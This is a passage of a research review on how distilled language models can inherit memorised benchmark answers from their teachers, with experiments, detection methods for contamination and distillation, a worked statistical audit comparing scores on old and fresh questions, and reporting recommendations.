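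The distilled Qwen3 models completed far fewer problems than their undistilled versions. A simple explanation is that a model trained for conversation tends to answer even an unfinished question, whereas a model trained only on raw text tends to continue it, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that distillation removes memorised text. The distilled Qwen3-14B still correctly answered 24.8% of the MATH-500 problems cut to 60%, down from 49.6% before distillation. But the conversational version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 15.0% correctly, so some problems can be solved from part of the question without having been memorised.

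Wu and colleagues also investigated an earlier finding that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, even though random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. They reproduced the rise, but when they repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They conclude that random rewards had helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorised.

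Part of the rise came from the format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 72.2% of MATH-500 right with plain questions but only 50.6% with its official chat format, so it could gain more than 20 points just by getting used to that format. A student trained on a teacher's chat answers also gets used to the format. Comparing it with its undistilled version in chat format would therefore make the teacher seem more helpful, or more contaminated, than it was.

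### Test questions in teacher-written text

A student's gain from test questions in its teacher's text is easily mistaken for hidden transfer. In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) warn that benchmark questions can end up in distillation data by accident. *K2-Horizon* lists synthetic data built from benchmark problems as one way test items enter a large training set.

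Spiesberger and colleagues give the example of a CodeForces problem in which Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Olmo 3's supervised training data contains the same problem in slightly different words, with the same names and numerical limits. A model probably wrote the solution there, because it ends by offering a fuller version or more explanation, as chatbots often do.

That solution is also wrong. Bob is supposed to keep Alice's total low, but in the program he chooses whatever is best for her. A student trained on this text would become familiar with the question without learning the right answer. Overlap figures therefore measure how much of a test is in the training data, but not how much the overlap raised the score.

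Spiesberger and colleagues added rewritten test items to otherwise clean training data to measure the effect on scores. They used MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over stories, for which they had found no duplicates in the data they searched. They split 250 items into halves and made four rewritten versions of each item in one half. These 500 texts replaced 500 of the 10,000 examples in a clean training set. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

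| Model | Half of MuSR | Clean data | With rewritten items | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | In the training data | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B | Not in the data | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | In the training data | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Not in the data | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | In the training data | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Not in the data | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

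Training on rewritten test items raised scores by 10 to 11 points, even on the half of the test that the researchers had left out. A teacher that paraphrases part of a test could therefore improve its student's score on the rest without any hidden transfer. The Olmo result is less certain than the two Qwen results, because part of the gap appeared only when the model trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes.

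The researchers chose four duplicates per item to match a rate they had estimated from real data. For MBPP, about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were true duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 in 10,000. They call this estimate conservative, but MBPP consists of simple exercises, such as keeping only the even numbers in a list, that also appear in many textbooks and websites. The rate for a harder test is probably much lower, and fewer duplicates might have a smaller effect.

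Test items can also get past a filter through translation. NVIDIA used Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents into 12 Indian languages, producing about 2.5 trillion tokens, and included some of the text in Super's training. If an English page quoted a test question, its translation would contain the question too, and a filter that checks for the English wording would miss it.

After this training, Super's score on Indian-language versions of GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, rose from 72.67% to 82.49%. Better understanding of the languages could explain this rise without a leak. Super also became much better at translating into them, and a model that understands questions better will answer more of them correctly. The training mixture also included natural text in the same languages, and NVIDIA did not separate its effect from that of the translations.

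### Distilled and undistilled Qwen3 on old and new tests

A student that inherited memorised answers should improve more on old tests than on new ones. This can be roughly checked with results from Wu and colleagues, who tested three sizes of Qwen3 before and after post-training, which for these sizes includes distillation. They asked for one answer per question, without the chat format.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
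|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 68.0% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 6% |
| Qwen3-4B, distilled | 58.4% | 16.7% | 13.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 70.8% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B, distilled | 62.6% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 9% |
| Qwen3-14B, before | 74.0% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B, distilled | 74.0% | 13.3% | 26.7% | 9% |

The three undistilled models together got 15 of 90 answers right on AIME 2024 and 6 of 90 on AIME 2025. Direct contamination is one likely cause, since all three could complete problems from the older exam. The 14-billion-parameter model gave the right answer to five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems after seeing 40% of each problem's text. The 2025 exam may also have been harder, and chance could explain part of the difference, because the three models answered the same 30 questions on each exam.

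The distilled models got 15 of 90 right on AIME 2024, the same as before distillation, and 17 of 90 on AIME 2025, so they improved only on the newer exam. Inherited AIME 2024 answers would have raised the score on the older exam instead. Distillation may have passed on real skill from the teachers while weakening the students' own memory of the older problems.

There are other explanations. AIME 2025 took place in February 2025, before the release of Qwen3, so the teachers could have trained on the contest's problems. The distilled models' training also included practice in answering questions, which may have helped most on problems they could not recall.

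The distilled models' lower MATH-500 scores may come from the test settings rather than memorisation. Wu and colleagues left out the chat format and limited each response to 4,096 tokens. Reasoning models often write much more than that before they reach an answer, so the limit may have cut some of them off. The scores may therefore understate what the distilled models can do and hide an inherited gain.

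The large gaps between MATH-500 and LiveMathBench scores are weak evidence of contamination on their own, because the new test is much harder. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could recite much of MATH-500, fell from 72.2% on the old test to 7.0% on the new one. The conversational Llama 3.1 8B also fell, from 43.6% to 3.0%, even though the undistilled Llama had recited almost none of MATH-500. Qwen lost more points, but Llama lost a larger share of its score.

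Small tests can also mislead about which exam a model does better on. With one answer per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B appeared to do better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, at 16.7% against 13.3%. Averaged over 16 answers per question, it scored 6.9% on AIME 2025 and 18.3% on AIME 2024. The AIME scores for Qwen3 in the table come from single answers to 30 questions, so they could be just as misleading.

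## How to check whether a distilled model's score was inherited

Searching a student's training data for test questions can't detect answers inherited through clean data. It is still worth searching for both exact copies and paraphrases, because the teacher may have written test questions into the student's training text.

Other checks look for traces of memorisation in the student, examine the teacher, or compare the student's scores on old and new questions. Only a comparison of scores can measure how much inherited memorisation raised the student's score.

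### Looking for traces in the student

Many contamination tests look for signs that a model has memorised a question. One method samples 50 answers to the same question and flags the question if the answers are nearly identical. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, trained small Pythia models on data that included test questions, then tried this method on them. The table shows how often it correctly distinguished questions in the training data from other questions, using a 410-million-parameter model and GSM8K problems. The last column is for another method, which flags a question if the model predicts its wording unusually well. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

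| Weights trained | Copies of each test question | Identical answers | Predicted wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adaptation, rank 8 | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| Low-rank adaptation, rank 256 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Low-rank adaptation, rank 256 | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| All | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| All | 10 | 96% | 100% |

The first method worked only when training had made the model repeat itself, and a model could learn from leaked questions without doing so. The second method did better but needs the model's token probabilities. Both accuracy figures are optimistic, because Sela chose each method's cut-off and measured its accuracy on the same questions.

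These models had trained on the test questions. A student that inherited answers through clean data was never trained on the questions' wording, so either method may find less evidence in it. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* gives another reason for caution. Most of the ten detection methods it tested did little better than guessing on advanced reasoning models whose final training had included benchmark questions.

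In *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models*, Zhang and colleagues proposed a test for whether a question was in a student's distillation data. It relies on students choosing more of their tokens with near certainty when answering questions they trained on. But a negative result doesn't show whether the teacher trained on that question.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, looked for inherited traits in a student's weights without knowing the traits in advance. They had one teacher write several datasets on different tasks, trained a copy of the same base model on each, and looked for a change in the weights that all the copies shared. Exaggerating that change made the model mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. The method may not work for memorised answers, because hundreds of them might not produce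 one consistent change, and exaggerating the change might not produce anything a person would recognise. It also assumes that the teacher and student share a base model.

### Checking the teacher

The most direct check is to search the teacher's training data. If the data contain no form of the test, the teacher has no memorised answers to pass on, unless it inherited some from a teacher of its own. Mansurov and colleagues recommend choosing teachers trained on known data, such as those from LLM360, a project for fully transparent language models. However, most developers don't publish their training data, and published data can still be contaminated, as the leaks in Olmo 3 showed.

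Benchmark creators can make contamination easier to detect by watermarking the questions before publication. A language model rewrites the questions, slightly favouring words selected by a secret key. A model trained on them becomes slightly more likely to predict those words, and anyone with the key can test for this. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* describes a 2025 experiment with billion-parameter models trained from scratch. Contamination was easier to detect with stronger watermarks and more copies of the questions, and uncontaminated models gave p-values of about 0.5, as expected.

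With weaker watermarks, this test can miss contamination. In *STAMP Your Content* (2025), it gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13 on two benchmarks, even though the model had trained on four copies of each question. STAMP's own method is to publish one rewording of each question, keep others private, and check whether a model predicts the public version better. This gave much lower p-values in the same comparison, but *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) reports that it had a false-positive rate of 15.8% on MMLU at a threshold that should have given 5%.

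Watermark tests work better on the teacher than on the student, because they detect training on the questions' wording. They require a benchmark that was published with a watermark.

### Identifying the teacher

A developer may not say which model it used as a teacher. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) found that word overlap between a student's and a teacher's outputs does not reliably identify the teacher, although students tend to copy their teacher's grammatical patterns. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) proposes a method for detecting distillation that needs the student's weights but not the teacher's weights or the training data.

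Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compared the student with an earlier version of itself. They collected text from each candidate teacher and calculated

score = average log probability under the student − average log probability under the earlier version

The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher, because distillation makes a teacher's text more predictable to the student. Subtracting the earlier version's result removes the advantage of text that any model could easily predict.

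The method ranked the true teacher first among four candidates for all 19 students that the researchers distilled themselves, and first among ten candidates for seven released students of DeepSeek-R1. In one experiment, training on only 32 of the teacher's answers was enough for the method to identify the teacher.

It was harder to decide whether the teacher was among the candidates. The researchers used other students, whose teachers they knew, to set a threshold for how far ahead the top candidate had to be. They then removed the true teacher from the list and counted how often the method wrongly named another model.

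| True teacher | Students | Teacher detected | False alarms, threshold set with this teacher's other students | False alarms, threshold set without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column applies to an auditor facing an unfamiliar teacher, and there 5 of 19 tests gave a false alarm. The method also failed completely on the released students when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, so it may not work for teachers that hide their reasoning. It can also be hard to tell which models learned from which. The method ranked R1 first as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but Rawat and colleagues treat this as a possibility to investigate, not a finding.

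A teacher's owner can get stronger evidence by watermarking the teacher's output. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (*Watermark Basins*, 2026) trained 1,200 students on watermarked reasoning from one teacher. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, their method detected 79% of the students when the watermark used a one-token window and 45% when it used a three-token window. The best earlier method detected 29% and 1.3%. Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026, but only someone with the secret key can test a student for the watermark.

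An auditor who identifies the teacher knows which model's training data to investigate, but not whether the teacher was contaminated or whether the student's score is too high.

### Comparing scores on old and fresh questions

Comparing scores does not require access to any training data. If a student does much better on a public test than on fresh questions of the same difficulty, its public score is inflated, whether the answers came from its own data or from its teacher.

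The old and new tests are rarely equally difficult, so *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) used 20 other models to correct for the difference. It fitted a curve to these models' scores on both tests and used it to predict a model's score on the old test from its score on the new one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new test, so the curve predicts 37% on the old one. The model actually scores 72%, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

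This method detected 98% of deliberately contaminated models when the new test used newly written questions. When the new test only rephrased the old questions, the method detected 89% of the models that had trained on the original wording. These models had trained directly on the questions, and the method would probably miss more cases of inherited contamination, where the gains are usually smaller.

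This method is also less reliable if several of the comparison models learned from the same contaminated teacher as the student. Their scores are then inflated too, so the curve's estimate of a normal score includes some of the inflation. *Excess Separability* points out that assuming the comparison models are clean repeats the assumption being tested in the student. Dekoninck and colleagues note that contaminated comparison models make their test more conservative, so it misses more real cases.

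### Why rewording the old questions is not enough

The easiest way to make fresh questions is to reword the old ones. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) measured how much contamination this hides. They trained four small models on 100 GSM8K questions, then tested them on those questions and on unseen paraphrases. The table gives the gains in percentage points, relative to 100 similar questions left out of training and averaged over four training runs.

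| Model | Gain on the original wording | Gain on paraphrases | Difference an auditor would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 |
| Average | 25.2 | 19.2 | 6.0 |

About 76% of the gain carried over to the paraphrases, so an auditor comparing scores on the original and paraphrased questions would miss that part. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. On ARC-Challenge, where the rewritten questions kept the original answer options, one model gained 49 points on the original questions and 51 on the rewritten ones, so the comparison did not reveal the gain.

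Inherited answers could be even harder to detect by paraphrasing the test questions, because a student trained on clean data has never read the original wording and so has little reason to do better on it than on a paraphrase. The test should therefore use new problems with new answers. GSM1k, for example, is a set of new problems written to match GSM8K. According to Opoku and Banahene, some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while others scored about the same on both.

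New problems are harder to match for difficulty than reworded ones, but even rewording can change difficulty a lot. Opoku and Banahene cite an analysis by Xiao and Cheng in which clean models scored about 21 points lower on paraphrases of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, than on the original questions. Adding more questions does not solve this. In one simulation with 800 questions in each set, 95% intervals contained the true value only 44.5% of the time when there was an unnoticed five-point difference in difficulty.

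### A worked audit

A developer can use a student of a clean teacher to correct for any difference in difficulty between old and fresh questions. In a made-up example, the developer trains two students that differ only in their teacher, and tests both on 500 old questions and 500 fresh ones.

| Student's teacher | Old questions | Fresh questions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
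| Clean | 74% | 71% | 3 points |

The clean teacher's student inherited no answers, so its three-point gap suggests that the fresh questions are slightly harder. If they are harder by the same amount for both students, the suspect teacher's student has an excess gap of 8 − 3 = 5 points. It also scored one point higher than the clean teacher's student on the fresh questions, which could be real skill.

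A score of p on n questions has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If the four scores came from independent samples, their variances would add up, and the standard error of the excess gap would be

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.72 × 0.28 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.71 × 0.29) / 500] ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 points. The 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from −2.6 to 12.6 points. The audit has not shown that the student inherited anything, but it has not ruled out a large inherited gain either. With 5,000 questions of each kind and the same scores, the standard error would be 1.2 points and the interval 2.6 to 7.4. That would be good evidence of inheritance.

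Few benchmarks have 5,000 questions, but the developer can do better with 500. The calculation above treats the students as if they had answered different questions. When both answer the same ones, an unusually easy set helps both of them, and most of that luck cancels out when the developer subtracts one score from the other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the error from the difference on each question. Suppose the students' answers break down like this:

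| Questions | Both right | Only the suspect teacher's student right | Only the clean teacher's student right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 340 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Fresh | 305 | 55 | 50 | 90 |

The scores are the same as before. The variance of the difference on a single question is the share of questions on which the students disagree, minus the square of the difference between their scores. This is 0.18 − 0.06² = 0.1764 for the old questions and 0.21 − 0.01² = 0.2099 for the fresh ones. The standard error of the excess gap is now

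√[(0.1764 + 0.2099) / 500] ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points, and the interval runs from −0.4 to 10.4. This still narrowly includes zero.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only the overall scores. When two models answer the same questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.7 points, close to the exact answer.

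Asking each question several times and averaging the results can reduce the error further, because a model may get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, the smallest reliably detectable difference between two typical models falls from 11 points to 8 when researchers compare answers task by task, and to between 2 and 4 when they also average repeated answers. If averaging halved the error in our example to 1.4 points, the interval would be about 2.3 to 7.7, and 500 questions of each kind would be enough.

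These formulas are unreliable on very small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that on one half of AIME 2025, which has 15 questions, some error bars had zero width and others extended beyond the possible range of scores. Related questions also provide less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that standard errors could be a third of the correct size on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

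The formulas also don't account for random variation between training runs. In the experiments by Opoku and Banahene, the gain on the original wording varied by eight or nine points between runs of the same model. A developer should therefore train several students from each teacher and check that the excess gap persists. With one student from each, even 5,000 questions would show only that the two students differ, which might not be because of their teachers.

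### What a developer can do

The best-supported step is a clean-teacher control, in which the teacher is retrained without the test, because it isolates the inherited gain. Luo and colleagues used this design on eight classification benchmarks. Retraining is expensive, however, and a developer who uses another company's model can't do it. A possible substitute is an older teacher whose training ended before the test was published, but this is weaker evidence because the two teachers will also differ in skill.

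Reporting the student's score before distillation takes little work and shows how much of the final score the student already had. Without it, readers might blame the teacher for answers the student memorised in its own pretraining. The developer should test the student before and after distillation with the same prompts and let it finish its answers. In one of Opoku and Banahene's tests, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71% on GSM8K questions with a 320-token limit, and 93% with a 768-token limit and a scoring program that recognised its answer format.

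Private and new tests protect against memorised answers from any source, as long as the questions stay out of training data. Mansurov and colleagues suggest leaderboards that score a model's answers without revealing the correct ones. They also note that errors would be harder for outsiders to find in a private test, since outsiders found many in MMLU because they could read it. Tests can also leak when researchers use them. They cite a review in which about 42% of the papers examined had exposed benchmark data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

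Angulo and colleagues argue that a private test prevents only direct contamination. A model with web access, for example, could still look up answers during the test.

Developers can try to weaken the transfer by briefly fine-tuning the teacher, removing memorised texts or changing the temperature. Experiments on these measures tested recall or random labels, so the measures' effect on inherited benchmark scores is unknown.

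Whatever a developer does, it should report the result along with the score. Angulo and colleagues propose a short form covering the groups of questions tested, the effort spent on getting good answers from the model, the contamination checks, and whether the questions have been regenerated. Developers can answer "unknown" rather than guess. In their review of 41 model reports and evaluation papers, Angulo and colleagues found that only 13% stated how much effort had gone into getting answers, and none covered all five kinds of contamination in the reviewers' classification. These figures are approximate because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

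For a distilled model, the form should also name the teacher and its version, give the student's score before distillation, and state whether the teacher could have trained on the test, though this last answer will often have to be "unknown".

### What a reader can conclude from a public score

Readers often know only a model's score on a public test and the name of its teacher. They cannot tell from these whether the score was inherited, even if the developer says the student's data were clean.

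A student can't have inherited memorised answers from its teacher if the test was written after the teacher's training ended. If the test is older, inheritance is possible, but the reader can't estimate how much it raised the score, because gains in the experiments ranged from less than one point to nearly 50. A lead of two or three points over a rival on an old public test is therefore weak evidence that a distilled model is better. If the model keeps its lead on a test written after its teacher was trained, inherited answers can't be the reason.
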